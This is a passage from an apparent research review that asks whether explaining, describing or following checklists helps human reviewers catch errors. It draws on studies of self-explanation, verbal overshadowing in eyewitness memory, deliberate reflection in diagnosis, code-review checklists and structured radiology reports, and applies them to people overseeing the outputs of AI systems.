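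The other experiment used people instead of vehicles. The 164 participants learned which of ten individuals often gave to charity, which age and personality each predicted either perfectly or with two exceptions. The control group expected to explain the behaviour later but didn't do so while studying. Both groups had the same fixed time. When the patterns had exceptions, explainers made more errors (d = 0.54), and they still made more errors on the exceptions in the fifth and last round. When the patterns were reliable, explaining made no difference. The evidence that explaining impaired learning overall was stronger than the evidence that it did more harm on exceptions than on ordinary cases, which was borderline (p = 0.054).

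These comparisons are unusually well controlled. Participants had equal study time for each item, and both groups in the vehicle experiment talked, so neither extra time nor speaking can explain the difference.

A subtle flaw in an AI system's output resembles these exceptions in that it can be a single bad sentence in a page of good ones. But Williams and colleagues' participants had to learn exceptions that were true, whereas an overseer has to reject claims that are false. Strong attachment to a pattern could help an overseer do this, provided that the pattern is correct and the flaw breaks it.

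Explaining could improve detection of one error and worsen detection of another on the same page. The passage that Chi's eighth-graders read includes a rule with an exception. Veins generally carry blood that is low in oxygen, but the pulmonary veins carry oxygen-rich blood from the lungs to the heart. Suppose a reviewer has been explaining each sentence of a model's page on circulation and now has the general rule firmly in mind. If the model claims that a vein in the leg carries oxygen-rich blood, the reviewer should notice at once. If it correctly describes the pulmonary veins, the reviewer may raise a false alarm. If it wrongly states that the pulmonary veins carry blood low in oxygen, the reviewer may miss the error because it fits the rule.

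Errors that fit a general rule are probably more dangerous than errors that break one. Language models learn from what people usually write, so some of their mistakes are likely to come from applying a general rule to a case where it doesn't hold. A reader who is looking for patterns will have trouble catching these mistakes.

Other flaws don't involve patterns. A reviewer can't work out from a general principle that a speed-up should be 2.25× and not 2.5×, and has to compare the paper's abstract with its results. Explaining might prompt that comparison, since 41% of the explanations that Chi and colleagues analysed connected a sentence to earlier ones, and the students who explained most made an average of 17 connections between different topics, against three for those who explained least. But explaining might equally lead a reviewer to think about why the method is faster and overlook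 the figure. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment by Needham and Begg (1991) that suggests this second possibility. People who explained the solutions to riddle-like problems were better at solving similar problems than people who had memorised them, but remembered the original examples less well.

Self-explanation should be well suited to catching the meiosis error, because there are reasons for the order of events. Even so, a reviewer who only vaguely remembers the subject could ask why the cell copies its DNA at that point and answer that it needs two copies before it divides. That answer is true and fits the general pattern, but it doesn't reveal the error.

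### Finding out that you can't explain it

Trying and failing to explain something can show people that they understand it less well than they thought. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. Participants then wrote step-by-step accounts of how some of the devices worked and rated their understanding again. The second ratings were lower. People had mistaken general familiarity with the devices for knowledge of the mechanism, which Rozenblit and Keil called the illusion of explanatory depth. The illusion was much weaker for procedures, perhaps because people who have followed a recipe know from experience whether they can do it.

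Reviewers may suffer from the same illusion when they read a fluent explanation by a language model. Some would discover that they hadn't followed the argument if they had to reconstruct it in their own words. VanLehn, Jones and Chi (1992), in *A Model of the Self-Explanation Effect*, report that students who explain examples to themselves also judge their own understanding more accurately, although this could again be because better students do both. Asking reviewers how well they understood the output would be quicker, but metacognitive prompts of this kind had the smallest effect in Bisra's analysis. *The Psychologist*, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, sensibly suggests that this is because explaining one's own state of knowledge doesn't involve elaborating on the material or connecting its parts.

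Recognising that one doesn't understand an output is different from knowing that it is wrong. If reviewers can only approve or reject, those who recognise their ignorance may start rejecting everything they can't follow, which lowers the criterion without raising d′. Or they may approve the output despite their doubt, as the *EduPanel* expert did with the meiosis error. Recognising a lack of understanding is much more useful if reviewers can pass the output to someone who knows the subject.

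Self-explanation also works better against ignorance than against false beliefs. Bisra describes a later analysis of data from Chi's 1994 experiment, which showed that over half of the students had coherent but mistaken models of the circulatory system. People with fragmentary knowledge tend to notice the gaps, but those with a coherent wrong model can produce an explanation that makes sense to them. A reviewer who firmly believes that cells copy their DNA in prophase will explain the meiosis sentence easily and approve it with more confidence.

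## When does putting a judgement into words make it worse?

People can also get a judgement wrong because they put it into words. For example, people who have just described a face are worse at recognising it. Psychologists call this verbal overshadowing, and large replications have confirmed it. It probably matters less for overseers than for eyewitnesses, partly because some of the loss comes from people answering more cautiously, and partly because most of the experiments test memory, while a reviewer usually has the output on screen.

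### The bank robber

In *Verbal overshadowing of visual memories*, Schooler and Engstler-Schooler (1990) showed people a 44-second video of a staged bank robbery and then gave them an unrelated task for 20 minutes. Half of the participants then spent five minutes describing the robber in writing, while the others listed US states and their capitals. Everyone then saw photographs of eight people, including the robber, and had to pick him out or say that he wasn't there. Participants who had described the robber were less likely to identify him (39%) than those who had listed capitals (64%).

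In another experiment from the same paper, people described the robber straight after the video and waited ten minutes before the lineup. The gap was 22 points, but the sample was so small that the 95% confidence interval ran from less than one point to 44.

Alogna, Attaya, Aucoin and colleagues (2014), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the work with the original video and lineup. Thirty-one laboratories tried to copy the version with the 20-minute wait, but their shared instructions put the description and the filler task (a crossword) in the wrong order. Jonathan Schooler had checked the instructions and missed the mistake. One laboratory later noticed it, and the organisers arranged a second round with the right order before anyone had analysed the results. Twenty-two laboratories completed that round.

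Wilson, Seale-Carlisle and Mickes (2018), in *The Effects of Verbal Descriptions on Performance in Lineups and Showups*, report the share of people who identified the robber in each version.

| When people described the robber | Study | After describing him | Without describing him | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes after the video | 1990 | 39% | 64% | −25 points |
| 20 minutes after the video | 2014, 22 laboratories | 38% | 54% | −16 points |
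| Straight after the video | 1990 | 49% | 71% | −22 points |
| Straight after the video | 2014, 31 laboratories | 51% | 55% | −4 points |

Alogna and colleagues write that people were 16% or 4% less likely to choose the robber, but these figures are differences in percentage points. The larger difference, between 54% and 38%, is a relative decrease of about 30%.

The 16-point loss is well supported. Its confidence interval runs from 12 to 20 points, and every laboratory found a loss of at least ten. The four-point loss is much harder to detect. Its interval runs from about 1 to 7 points, and no single laboratory's result differed reliably from zero, so anyone who only counted significant results would have concluded that there was no effect.

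An earlier meta-analysis by Meissner and Brigham (2001) falls between the two, with an average loss of about 12 points when Alogna and colleagues re-analysed its data using their own measure. Its studies used different faces, delays and filler tasks, and some found that describing the face had no effect or helped. Francis (2012) argued that the literature contained more significant results than such small samples should have produced, which suggests that researchers had left failures unpublished. The 2014 project removed that doubt about the basic effect, because all the laboratories registered their plans beforehand and reported whatever they found.

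Changing the order of the tasks changed both the wait before describing the robber and the wait between the description and the lineup. In *Nonlinear effect amplification*, Protzko, Lundmark and colleagues (2023) tried to find out when the harm begins. They had 4,501 American adults either describe the robber or list capitals 5, 10, 15 or 20 minutes after the video, and kept the total time between video and lineup constant. Describing him after 5 or 10 minutes made practically no difference, but describing him after 15 or 20 minutes cut identifications by 7 and 6 points. In a second study of 3,174 people, describing him after 11, 12.5 and 14 minutes cut identifications by 3, 5 and 8 points.

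Protzko and colleagues infer that memory becomes vulnerable suddenly, at around 12 to 14 minutes. But each estimate has a standard error of about three points, so the threshold could easily be somewhere else, or the change could be gradual. Two of their other results are more useful for designing a review form. A one-minute description did about as much harm as a five-minute one, so keeping the comment box short may not help. And in their pilot tests the effect disappeared among people using phones or tablets, for no obvious reason, so small changes in a procedure can easily remove it.

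### Poorer recognition or more caution?

The robber was present in every lineup in the 1990 and 2014 studies, so "not present" was always the wrong answer. Anyone who became more cautious about picking someone would therefore seem to have a worse memory. A test of overseers that contained only flawed outputs would have the same problem.

The errors people made in 2014 suggest that caution played a part. Among people who failed to identify the robber, those who had described him were less likely to have picked someone innocent and more likely to have said he was absent. The difference was about 12 percentage points in the first round and 15 in the second.

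Clare and Lewandowsky (2004), in *Verbalizing facial memory*, had already tested this idea by including lineups without the culprit. People who had written a description were more reluctant to choose anyone, whether or not the culprit was there. When the researchers required everyone to choose someone, writing a description had no effect. Clare and Lewandowsky concluded that verbal overshadowing may change people's criterion for choosing someone while leaving their memory intact.

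Wilson and colleagues ran the most informative test, with almost 3,900 people in four experiments. They used the same robbery video, and half the participants saw only innocent people at the end. Two experiments used lineups of six, and the other two used a single photograph, which participants had to accept or reject as the robber. For lineups, the false identification rate in the table is the estimated chance of choosing one particular innocent person.

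| Test | When people described the robber | Robber identified (described / didn't) | Innocent person identified (described / didn't) | Ability to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lineup | Straight away | 52% / 49% | 9% / 11% | No reliable difference |
| Lineup | After 20 minutes | 38% / 62% | 7% / 9% | Worse after describing |
| Single photo | Straight away | 57% / 65% | 18% / 29% | No reliable difference |
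| Single photo | After 20 minutes | 43% / 68% | 17% / 25% | Worse after describing |

Describing the robber made people more cautious in all four experiments, but it made them worse at telling guilty from innocent only when the description came after a delay. The single-photo results can be converted into d′, which measures how well people told guilty from innocent, and c, which measures how cautious they were. With an immediate description, d′ was 1.09, against 0.94 without one (not a significant difference), while c rose from 0.08 to 0.37. With a delayed description, d′ fell from 1.14 to 0.78 and c rose from 0.10 to 0.57.

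In the delayed single-photo experiment, identifications of the robber fell by 25 points, from 68% to 43%. Greater caution accounts for roughly 11 of those points, and poorer discrimination for the other 14. If people's d′ had stayed at 1.14 and they had only become more cautious, lowering their false identification rate to 17%, they would still have identified him about 57% of the time.

Protzko and colleagues also tried to estimate how much of the loss was due to caution, by leaving out everyone who answered "not present". Their estimates were 10% of the effect at 15 minutes and 100% at 20 minutes, but 21% at 20 minutes when people wrote for only one minute. They had no lineups without the robber, and their estimates vary too much to be given much weight beside those of Wilson and colleagues.

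The same caution could make an overseer flag more outputs or fewer. Clare and Lewandowsky suggested that describing a face makes people realise how hard the task is, so they avoid accusing anyone. If flagging an AI system's output feels like an accusation, reviewers who write descriptions may flag less, which would lower both their catch rate and their false alarm rate. If approving the output feels riskier, as it might for a drug dose, the same doubt could make them flag more. A trial would have to measure whether flagging rises or falls in its own setting.

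Describing the robber reduced the number of people who could identify him, but it didn't make confident identifications less accurate. In the delayed single-photo experiment, 87% of high-confidence identifications were correct, whether or not people had described him.

### How words interfere with recognition

Since caution explains only part of the loss, describing a face must sometimes damage recognition itself. *Why do words hurt?* (Chin and Schooler, 2008) discusses two ways this could happen. One is recoding interference, in which people who describe a face create a second, verbal memory of it and later rely on that poorer record. The other is a shift in processing. Recognising a face depends mostly on how the whole face looks, but describing it makes people focus on separate features, such as the nose and eyebrows, and they may still do so when they reach the lineup.

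If recoding interference is responsible, bad descriptions should do the most harm, and some evidence fits this. Meissner, Brigham and Kelley (2001) found the strongest effect among people who had to fill 25 lines with description even if they felt they were guessing. Wilson and colleagues found that people who described the robber after 20 minutes used fewer of the words that distinguished him from the rest of the lineup. They then gave the descriptions to 128 students who hadn't seen the video. The students picked the robber 14% of the time after reading an immediate description and 3% of the time after reading a delayed one. Guessing would have given about 13% in a perfectly fair lineup, so even the immediate descriptions were almost useless, and the delayed ones may have led students to pick someone else.

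Other results are hard to reconcile with recoding interference. Chin and Schooler list several studies in which the quality of people's descriptions didn't predict whether they recognised the face. In Dodson and colleagues (1997), people saw a man's face and a woman's face, and describing either one impaired recognition of both. Westerman and Larsen (1997) found that describing a car impaired memory for a face. In both experiments, memory was impaired for a face that people hadn't described, so the content of the description can't have caused the impairment.

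A shift in processing would explain this, and Macrae and Lewis (2001) produced a similar effect without asking for a description. After the robbery video, they showed people large letters made up of small, different letters. People who reported the small letters identified the robber less often than a control group, and people who reported the large letters identified him more often. Finger (2002) found that listening to music or working on a maze after the description removed the harm, as we would expect if people return to their usual way of looking.

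Even so, the processing explanation isn't secure. Chin and Schooler admit that hardly anyone had checked directly whether describing a face makes people attend more to parts than to wholes. The results of Protzko and colleagues also fit it poorly. People who described the robber 15 minutes after the video did five more minutes of Sudoku before the lineup, yet the description impaired their performance as much as it did for people who went straight to the lineup. Chin and Schooler expect different mechanisms to operate in different situations, which seems right. Caution can't be the whole explanation either, since some other experiments found overshadowing even when people had to choose a face.

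On either account, the visual memory may survive. Brandimonte, Schooler and Gabbino (1997), in *Attenuating verbal overshadowing*, cite an experiment from the 1990 paper in which giving people less time to respond reduced the impairment. They interpret this to mean that people consult the accurate visual memory first and the biased verbal one afterwards, so a quick answer relies mainly on the visual memory.

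### Puzzles, analogies and jam

Verbal overshadowing would be a bigger problem for oversight if it affected reasoning and evaluation as well as memory. Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks (1993) tested this with insight problems, which people tend to solve by seeing the situation differently rather than by working through steps. In a typical puzzle, a prisoner whose rope reaches only halfway to the ground escapes by splitting it lengthwise and tying the two halves together. According to Chin and Schooler, people who thought aloud solved fewer insight problems than a control group, but did no worse on problems solvable by analysis.

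This finding has held up less well than the robber result. In *Turning the Lens*, Schooler (2014) acknowledges that the effect on insight problems became harder for him to obtain over time, as did the effects on analogies, music and maps. The most likely reason is that small early studies often exaggerate an effect, although Schooler suspects that something stranger may be involved. Gilhooly and colleagues found a loss only on spatial problems, so the harm may come from turning spatial thoughts into words and have little to do with insight.

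The experiment closest to an overseer's work concerns analogies. Sieck, Quinn and Schooler (1999) gave people pairs of stories and asked how soundly they matched. Some pairs shared only superficial details, such as names and places, while others had the same underlying structure. Chin and Schooler report that people who listed reasons for their ratings gave all the matches higher ratings and were worse at telling real analogies from superficial ones. If overseers behaved the same way, writing down their reasons would make them more lenient and less accurate. Asking for reasons probably raises the ratings of superficial matches most, because they have plenty of details to write down. But this is one experiment, from the line of research on analogies that Schooler says became harder to reproduce.

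Giving reasons can also change what people prefer. Wilson and Schooler (1991) had people taste strawberry jams and asked some of them to list and analyse their reasons for liking or disliking each one. The people who weren't asked for reasons gave ratings closer to those of expert tasters from a consumer magazine. One plausible explanation is that people who must give reasons mention whatever is easiest to name, such as lumpiness, and then adjust their opinion to fit.

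Agreement with experts is a debatable standard here, because someone who prefers a jam that the experts dislike hasn't made a mistake. The result is still relevant to people who rate chatbot answers for tone or overall quality. They often have only an impression to go on, and having to give reasons may push them towards features that are easy to point to, such as length or headings. The jam study doesn't show whether this would make their ratings less useful.

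### Which AI errors are most at risk?

Two experiments suggest when describing something is likely to make people worse at recognising it. Melcher and Schooler (1996) had people taste a wine, describe it or do something else, and then pick it out from others. Describing the wine impaired recognition only in people who drank wine regularly but had no training in it. Novices had little perceptual skill for words to disrupt, and trained tasters had a vocabulary that matched what they could taste. Because people had chosen whether to become wine experts, Melcher and Schooler (2004) then trained people to recognise mushrooms. If the training was purely perceptual, describing a mushroom made people worse at recognising it later, but if the training taught concepts they could put into words, describing it tended to help.

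Putting a judgement into words therefore seems most likely to make it worse when people can perceive more than they can say. The risk seems smallest when they can state what would make an output wrong. Someone who uses a language model every day may, like the untrained wine drinker, sense that an answer is off without having learned to say why. A trained editor might be able to name the fault.

Here is how this test would sort some errors an AI system might make. The sorting is an inference, since none of these experiments used such tasks.

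| Error | Example | Can a reviewer state what is wrong? | Likely risk from articulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic slip | Rows that add up to 412 under a total of 421 | Yes, and another person can check it | Low |
| Subtly off argument | A claim that a remedy works because most people who took it recovered | Usually, after finding the faulty step | Low for a reviewer who knows what to look for, higher for one with only a vague doubt |
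| Manipulated image | A portrait with an altered mouth | Sometimes, if a shadow or an edge is wrong | Moderate to high |
| Odd tone | A condolence letter that reads like a sales email | Often only in part | High |

Reviewers who have to think aloud may miss even an arithmetic slip. In experiments by Russo and colleagues, thinking aloud made mental addition less accurate. Writing the sum down should avoid the problem.

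The argument is the hardest case to classify because explaining a judgement about it could help or hurt. A reviewer who asks whether each step follows may notice that nobody has reported how many people recovered without the remedy. Self-explanation is well suited to finding rule violations like this one. But a reviewer who feels only that the conclusion is too strong might list the argument's strengths, such as its clear structure and large sample, and talk themselves out of a correct suspicion.

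Whether writing worsens a reviewer's judgement of an image depends largely on what they have to write. Checking whether all the shadows fall the same way means applying a rule. Describing the face in general is closer to describing the robber, and might distract the reviewer from an overall impression that it looks wrong. Doctors similarly use both kinds of judgement in dermatology, recognising a skin lesion partly by its overall look and partly by checking it against features they can name.

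Overseers have a large advantage over witnesses because they can look again. A bad description can interfere with a witness's fading memory of a robber who has left the screen, but a reviewer can check a bad description of an AI-generated image against the image itself. Reviewers still rely on memory when the standard is in their heads, as when an editor judges whether a paragraph sounds like a particular author. But for most reviewing, the 16-point loss in the delayed version probably overstates the harm. The X-ray readers tested by Littlefair and colleagues, who had the image in front of them, showed no measurable loss of accuracy from thinking aloud. Even so, putting a judgement into words can make it worse when the material is in view, as Ali and Peebles found with line graphs.

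When reviewers are likely to sense an error before they can name it, it is sensible to have them record a quick verdict before they write anything. Describing the output can't impair a judgement they have already recorded, and comparing the quick verdict with the final one would show how writing changed it. Reviewers should also be able to flag an output that seems wrong without saying why. Otherwise, a reviewer who winces at a condolence letter but finds no factual error in it may have to let it through.

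## Do doctors and code reviewers catch more errors with a written procedure?

Deliberate reflection, a written procedure that helps doctors check their own diagnoses, also starts with recording a quick verdict before writing anything else. Doctors tend to do better with it if they go back to the evidence about the patient and know enough to interpret it. There is less evidence that written procedures help code reviewers or radiologists, and some evidence suggests the procedures do harm.

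### How deliberate reflection works

Mamede and Schmidt (2017), in *Reflection in Medical Diagnosis*, describe the steps that several experiments with hospital doctors have used:

1. Read the case and quickly write down the most likely diagnosis.
2. List the findings that support it, the findings that speak against it, and the findings you would expect if it were right but which are missing.
3. Name alternative diagnoses, as if the first one had proved wrong, and make the same three lists for each.
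4. Decide on a final diagnosis. (Some versions have the doctor rank all the candidates first.)

In an invented case, a doctor sees a 34-year-old woman who suddenly became breathless yesterday. She has a slight cough, a temperature of 37.7°C and sharp chest pain when she breathes in. Her heart is beating fast and her blood oxygen is low, but her lungs sound clear and her chest X-ray is normal. Her left calf has been swollen since a long flight last week. The doctor's first thought is pneumonia.

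| Diagnosis | For | Against | Expected but missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | Cough, raised temperature, breathlessness, pain on breathing in | Sudden onset, clear lungs | Shadow on the X-ray, high fever, phlegm |
| Blood clot in the lung | Sudden onset, pain on breathing in, fast heartbeat, low oxygen, swollen calf, recent flight | Little | Coughing up blood, though many patients don't |
| Collapsed lung | Sudden onset, sharp pain | Normal X-ray | Quieter breathing sounds on one side |

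The doctor now ranks the clot first and orders a scan to look for it. A doctor who only had to justify the diagnosis of pneumonia could have stopped after filling in the first cell of the table, which contains only true statements. To fill in the other columns, the doctor has to account for the calf and the normal X-ray. The procedure would work the same way if the first diagnosis came from an AI system, although doctors in the experiments checked their own diagnoses.

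A doctor who reflects on a diagnosis may keep a wrong one, which corresponds to a missed flaw, or abandon a right one, which corresponds to a false alarm. Most of the experiments report only how many final diagnoses were right, so their results don't separate the two errors.

### Does it lead to better diagnoses?

*Interventions to improve diagnostic decision making* (Prakash, Sladek and Schuwirth, 2019) reviewed 44 studies of ways to improve doctors' reasoning, with 4,380 participants in total. The pooled effect size for guided reflection was 0.38 (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.52). If scores are normally distributed, the average participant who reflected would outscore about 65% of those who didn't. This gain is useful but smaller than the 0.55 that Bisra reports for the effect of self-explanation on learning. Prakash and colleagues judged the evidence on the other methods, including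 checklists and workshops on cognitive bias, too flawed to pool.

The average covers some very different instructions. Mamede and Schmidt sorted 31 experiments and observational studies by when people reflected. (Two studies appear in both of the first two rows, and five didn't fit any row.)

| When people reflected | Studies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before offering any diagnosis | 4 | No gain over a quick diagnosis |
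| While checking a first diagnosis | 16 | Substantial gains with specific instructions, smaller or no gains with general ones |
| Throughout | 8 | Contradictory |

In a typical study from the first row, students listed the features of a skin condition or an electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity) before giving a diagnosis. Students who did this with ECGs noted more features that pointed to incorrect diagnoses. They had no hypothesis to test, so they couldn't tell which features mattered. An overseer who has to list everything odd about an AI system's output before forming an opinion could have the same problem.

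Doctors improved most when they followed specific steps to check their first diagnosis. In two studies of complex cases, this raised their accuracy by around 40% or more. It also helped doctors who had mistaken a case for a similar-looking disease they had recently seen. After the check, they did as well as on cases where nothing had misled them.

General encouragement to check did much less. In one study, doctors who were free to revise any diagnosis reconsidered only 8% of them, although only about 60% were accurate. The revised diagnoses improved considerably, but the average score across all cases rose only from 1.20 to 1.22 out of 2. A compulsory procedure may help partly because people have to check even when they feel sure of themselves.

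Mamede and Schmidt ran several of the most favourable experiments, so results from other groups are especially valuable. One negative result comes from *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* (Lambe, Hevey and Kelly, 2018), which randomly assigned 186 students in Dublin to diagnose four written cases by first impression or by guided reflection. The students who reflected had to name either two or six alternative diagnoses.

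| Group | First diagnosis right | Final diagnosis right | Right diagnosis among those listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First impression only | 47% | 47% | 47% |
| Two alternatives | 49% | 42% | 70% |
| Six alternatives | 45% | 41% | 72% |

The final diagnoses didn't differ significantly between the groups. Students who reflected changed 30 wrong diagnoses to right ones and 40 right ones to wrong ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Still, by a rough calculation, they abandoned about a fifth of their correct first diagnoses and corrected only about a seventh of their wrong ones.

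In about 70% of cases (last column), students who reflected had written down the right diagnosis, but they often failed to choose it. Having several guesses would have raised that figure somewhat by itself, but the procedure still seems to have helped them think of the answer without helping them recognise it. A reviewer could similarly write down the real flaw in an output, among several other worries, and still approve it.

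Lambe and colleagues suggest that students already reason slowly and analytically, so a procedure that requires it adds little. They also point out that their cases were difficult but not complex, since no patient had a second disease. Both explanations are plausible, but neither helps an organisation that doesn't know in advance which outputs are complex. Prakash and colleagues' average leaves this result out because they included only studies published up to 2016.

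### Haste or missing knowledge?

Deliberate reflection is based on the idea that doctors make mistakes because they trust a quick impression without examining it. Critics, including the medical education researcher Geoffrey Norman, say there is little evidence for this. If doctors go wrong because they don't know enough, making them slow down won't help. A doctor who has never learned that a clot can travel from the leg to the lungs will see no reason to write the swollen calf in any column.

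In two experiments, Norman and his colleagues told some residents (doctors in specialist training) to be quick and others to take their time and consider all the data. The second group was no more accurate. Across both groups, residents spent longer on the cases they got wrong than on the ones they got right, as one would expect if people slow down when they don't know the answer.

Mamede and Schmidt reply that the careful residents spent only about 20 seconds more on each case, too little for thorough reflection. This criticism of the experiments seems fair, but in making it they concede that a little extra time does nothing by itself. They cite a large study of an American certification exam that supports a compromise. Residents who spent longer on complex questions gave more correct answers, but faster answers were more often right on simple questions and among the weaker residents.

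Other evidence suggests that reflection only helps people use knowledge they already have. In one experiment, reflection didn't help students on cases far beyond their level, or on easy cases, where they had no errors to correct. *Deliberate reflection and clinical reasoning* (2023), an essay on 15 years of this research, concludes that the procedure's usefulness depends on how hard the problem is for the clinician. This dependence limits how much the procedure can help with scalable oversight.

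Suspicion may also explain some of the gains. In one study that Mamede and Schmidt review, doctors' diagnoses improved by 27% when researchers told them that the cases ahead were extremely complex but gave them no procedure to follow.

### Reflection on skin lesions

Dermatologists often recognise a skin condition by its overall look, so a written procedure might cause verbal overshadowing. *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* (Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues, 2019) tested deliberate reflection on 61 final-year medical students in Brazil. The students saw 12 pictures of lesions, including psoriasis, leprosy and melanoma, with no information about the patients. They had 30 seconds to give a diagnosis and rate their confidence from 1 to 10. For the next three and a half minutes, one group listed the visual features for and against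 their diagnosis and two alternatives, while the other searched a word puzzle for medical terms. Both groups then gave a final diagnosis.

| | Reflection | Puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis right | 46.0% | 40.5% |
| Final diagnosis right | 49.7% | 38.4% |
| Change | +3.8 points | −2.1 points |
| Final confidence | 64.3% | 58.9% |
| Overconfidence | 0.15 | 0.20 |

Costa Filho and colleagues call the effect substantial and emphasise the 11-point gap in final accuracy, but about half of that gap existed before anyone had reflected. The difference between the two changes in accuracy is a better measure. It was 5.9 points (p = 0.02), or less than one picture in 12. The researchers also assigned students in six groups by clinical rotation instead of randomising them individually, so one group may have had better teaching on skin disease, for example.

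Reflection did no measurable harm. These students described what they saw, as people do in experiments on verbal overshadowing, but their judgements improved slightly, perhaps because they could still see the picture.

The experiment also measured calibration, or how well people's confidence matches their accuracy. The overconfidence scores in the table are average confidence minus average accuracy, divided by 100, so a perfectly calibrated group would score zero. Reflection made no significant difference to these scores. On the six hardest pictures, both groups were right about 20% of the time and rated their confidence at about 56%. Listing evidence against a diagnosis apparently didn't make students any better at knowing when they were wrong, which matters for any organisation that asks reviewers to pass on cases they feel unsure about.

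The puzzle kept the total time equal but took students' attention off the lesions, so the reflection group spent three and a half more minutes studying each picture. A third group that studied the pictures for as long as the reflection group, but without writing, could have shown whether the lists contributed anything.

### Checklists in code review

Code reviewers check other people's work, so their task is closer to an AI overseer's than a doctor's is. In an experiment published in 2022, researchers hired 70 developers from an outsourcing company in India and asked them to find the defects in three changes to a text editor's code. The first change was small and had three defects, while the other two were large and had nine and ten. One group worked without guidance. Another had an 18-item checklist beside the code. A third had a guided checklist, which highlighted one class or method at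 a time and made the reviewer tick off each relevant question before moving on. The researchers analysed the results of 67 of the developers.

| | No guidance | Checklist | Guided checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found, small change | 7.4% | 13.6% | 20.0% |
| Defects found, large change A | 8.6% | 7.4% | 5.9% |
| Defects found, large change B | 1.2% | 4.0% | 2.3% |
| Defects found, overall | 7.0% | 9.7% | 7.3% |
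| Average total time | 51 minutes | 52 minutes | 82 minutes |

The guided checklist looked best on the small change, and the ordinary checklist looked best on large change B. The researchers think close guidance suits a short review but hinders a long one, where reviewers need freedom to move around the code. The data hardly support this explanation, though it could be right. The advantage on the small change disappeared once the researchers accounted for factors such as the developers' stress and hours of work, and the overall differences weren't significant. The guided group also spent half an hour longer than the group with no guidance and got practically the same result.

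The low detection rates are more informative than the differences between groups. The researchers made sure that each defect related to at least one checklist item, but developers with the checklist still missed about 90% of the defects. Most participants had little or no code review experience, and 39 had already worked more than eight hours that day. On both large changes, participants correctly answered fewer than half of the questions about what the code did. A prompt to check a method for errors is of little use to someone who doesn't understand the method. The two measures of success, the share of defects found and the number found per minute, also leave out false alarms.

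*Evaluating the Effects of Automated Test Results, Model Solutions, and Checklists* (Strickroth, 2026) does report figures for false alarms. First-year students in Munich reviewed each other's Java programs with one of three aids or with none. Automated tests determined whether each program was correct. The d′ and c values below are calculated from the paper's counts for the 566 reviews of programs that tests could fully check.

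| Aid | Flawed programs caught | Sound programs wrongly flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 7% | 1.04 | 0.97 |
| Checklist | 45% | 11% | 1.12 | 0.69 |
| Model solution | 30% | 11% | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Test results | 38% | 2% | 1.70 | 1.14 |

Strickroth recommends checklists, partly because students who had one caught the most flawed programs. But these students were hardly better than students with no aid at telling flawed programs from sound ones (d′), and they were clearly more willing to flag programs (lower c). If the students with no aid had been suspicious enough to flag 11% of sound programs, they would have caught about 42% of the flawed ones. So about nine of the 12 percentage points gained could come from greater willingness to flag programs.

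All of these differences are uncertain. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the aids, and each rate of wrongly flagged programs is based on one to ten cases. The groups also reviewed different mixes of assignments, because nobody had a checklist for the first assignment, which supplied 74 of the 163 unaided reviews. Students with a checklist took longer too, a median of 286 seconds compared with 169.

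Every student in this study had to write comments, with or without an aid. The median comment was 20 words long. Students without an aid still passed two-thirds of the flawed programs, and most students rated their confidence as high as the scale allowed. Requiring comments clearly didn't make these reviewers reliable, but the study can't show whether it helped, because no group gave verdicts without comments.

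In 35 of the reviews, students had downloaded the program, which let them run it. They caught 71% of the flawed programs and wrongly flagged none of the sound ones. In the remaining reviews, students caught 32% of the flawed programs and wrongly flagged 8% of the sound ones. The students who chose to download were probably more diligent or skilful, which would explain some of the difference. Even so, running a program tests whether it works much more directly than describing it does.

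Expert reviewers already do something like deliberate reflection. In *Code Review Comprehension*, Wurzel Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues (2025) watched ten experienced reviewers think aloud through 25 real reviews. The reviewers compared the code with the solution they expected and with one they would consider ideal. A form could encourage novices to do this by asking them to write down what a change ought to contain before they open it. Anything missing would then stand out. Nobody seems to have tested this, and Strickroth's results give some reason to doubt that it would work. His students had the lowest d′ when given a model solution for comparison, although many of them preferred that aid. Perhaps reviewers need to work out the expected solution themselves.

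### Structured radiology reports

Radiologists traditionally dictate their findings freely. A structured report gives them fixed headings, such as "bones" and "blood vessels", and they have to enter something under each. *Structured reporting in radiology*, a systematic review, included 63 studies comparing the two formats, but they varied too much for their results to be combined. Many measured how complete the reports were. For example, Dimarco and colleagues (2020) found that reports on pancreatic cancer left out fewer features of the tumour and nearby vessels when radiologists used a template. Fuller reports help surgeons, but they don't show that radiologists saw more, because a radiologist may see a feature and not mention it.

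In *Checklists May Be Safe, But They Don't Teach*, Powell, Silberzweig and colleagues (2012) introduced a checklist-style report for CT scans of the face at two training programmes and counted how often senior doctors had to add something the resident had missed. At the programme that required the new format, the share of scans with a miss rose from 15.7% to 27.2%. At the other programme, where residents used it for only 2.7% of scans, the share rose from 16.5% to 20.6%, but that increase wasn't significant. Half of the residents surveyed said the format hindered their search.

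This wasn't a randomised trial. It covered a year before the change and about six months after it, so the later residents could have been less experienced on average. Senior doctors may also have checked more strictly after the change, which could explain why misses rose at both programmes. Still, Powell and colleagues had hoped the format would reduce misses, and these problems are unlikely to have hidden a large benefit.

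Other results are weaker. Murphy's *Standardized reporting templates reduce residents' on-call turnaround times* describes a study in which a template for spinal scans made reports available sooner but didn't change detection rates. Radiology Business reports a more favourable study from the Mayo Clinic, in which residents who used a template for scans of head and neck arteries wrote reports that needed half as many revisions. Those residents may have missed fewer findings, or they may just have written tidier reports.

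The clearest benefit comes from a checklist that guides the search of an image. In a randomised experiment at Maastricht University, 40 medical students examined 18 chest X-rays, and half of them had a checklist of anatomical areas, common pitfalls and frequently missed diagnoses. On X-rays with several abnormalities, students with the checklist found 50% of the abnormalities and the others found 42% (p = 0.04). Both groups typed out their findings, so writing alone doesn't explain the difference. However, only two of the X-rays were normal, far too few to show whether the checklist also caused false alarms. Checklists also might not help experts. When Berbaum and colleagues gave one to experienced radiologists in 2006, it interfered with their usual way of reading.

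### Is it the writing or the looking?

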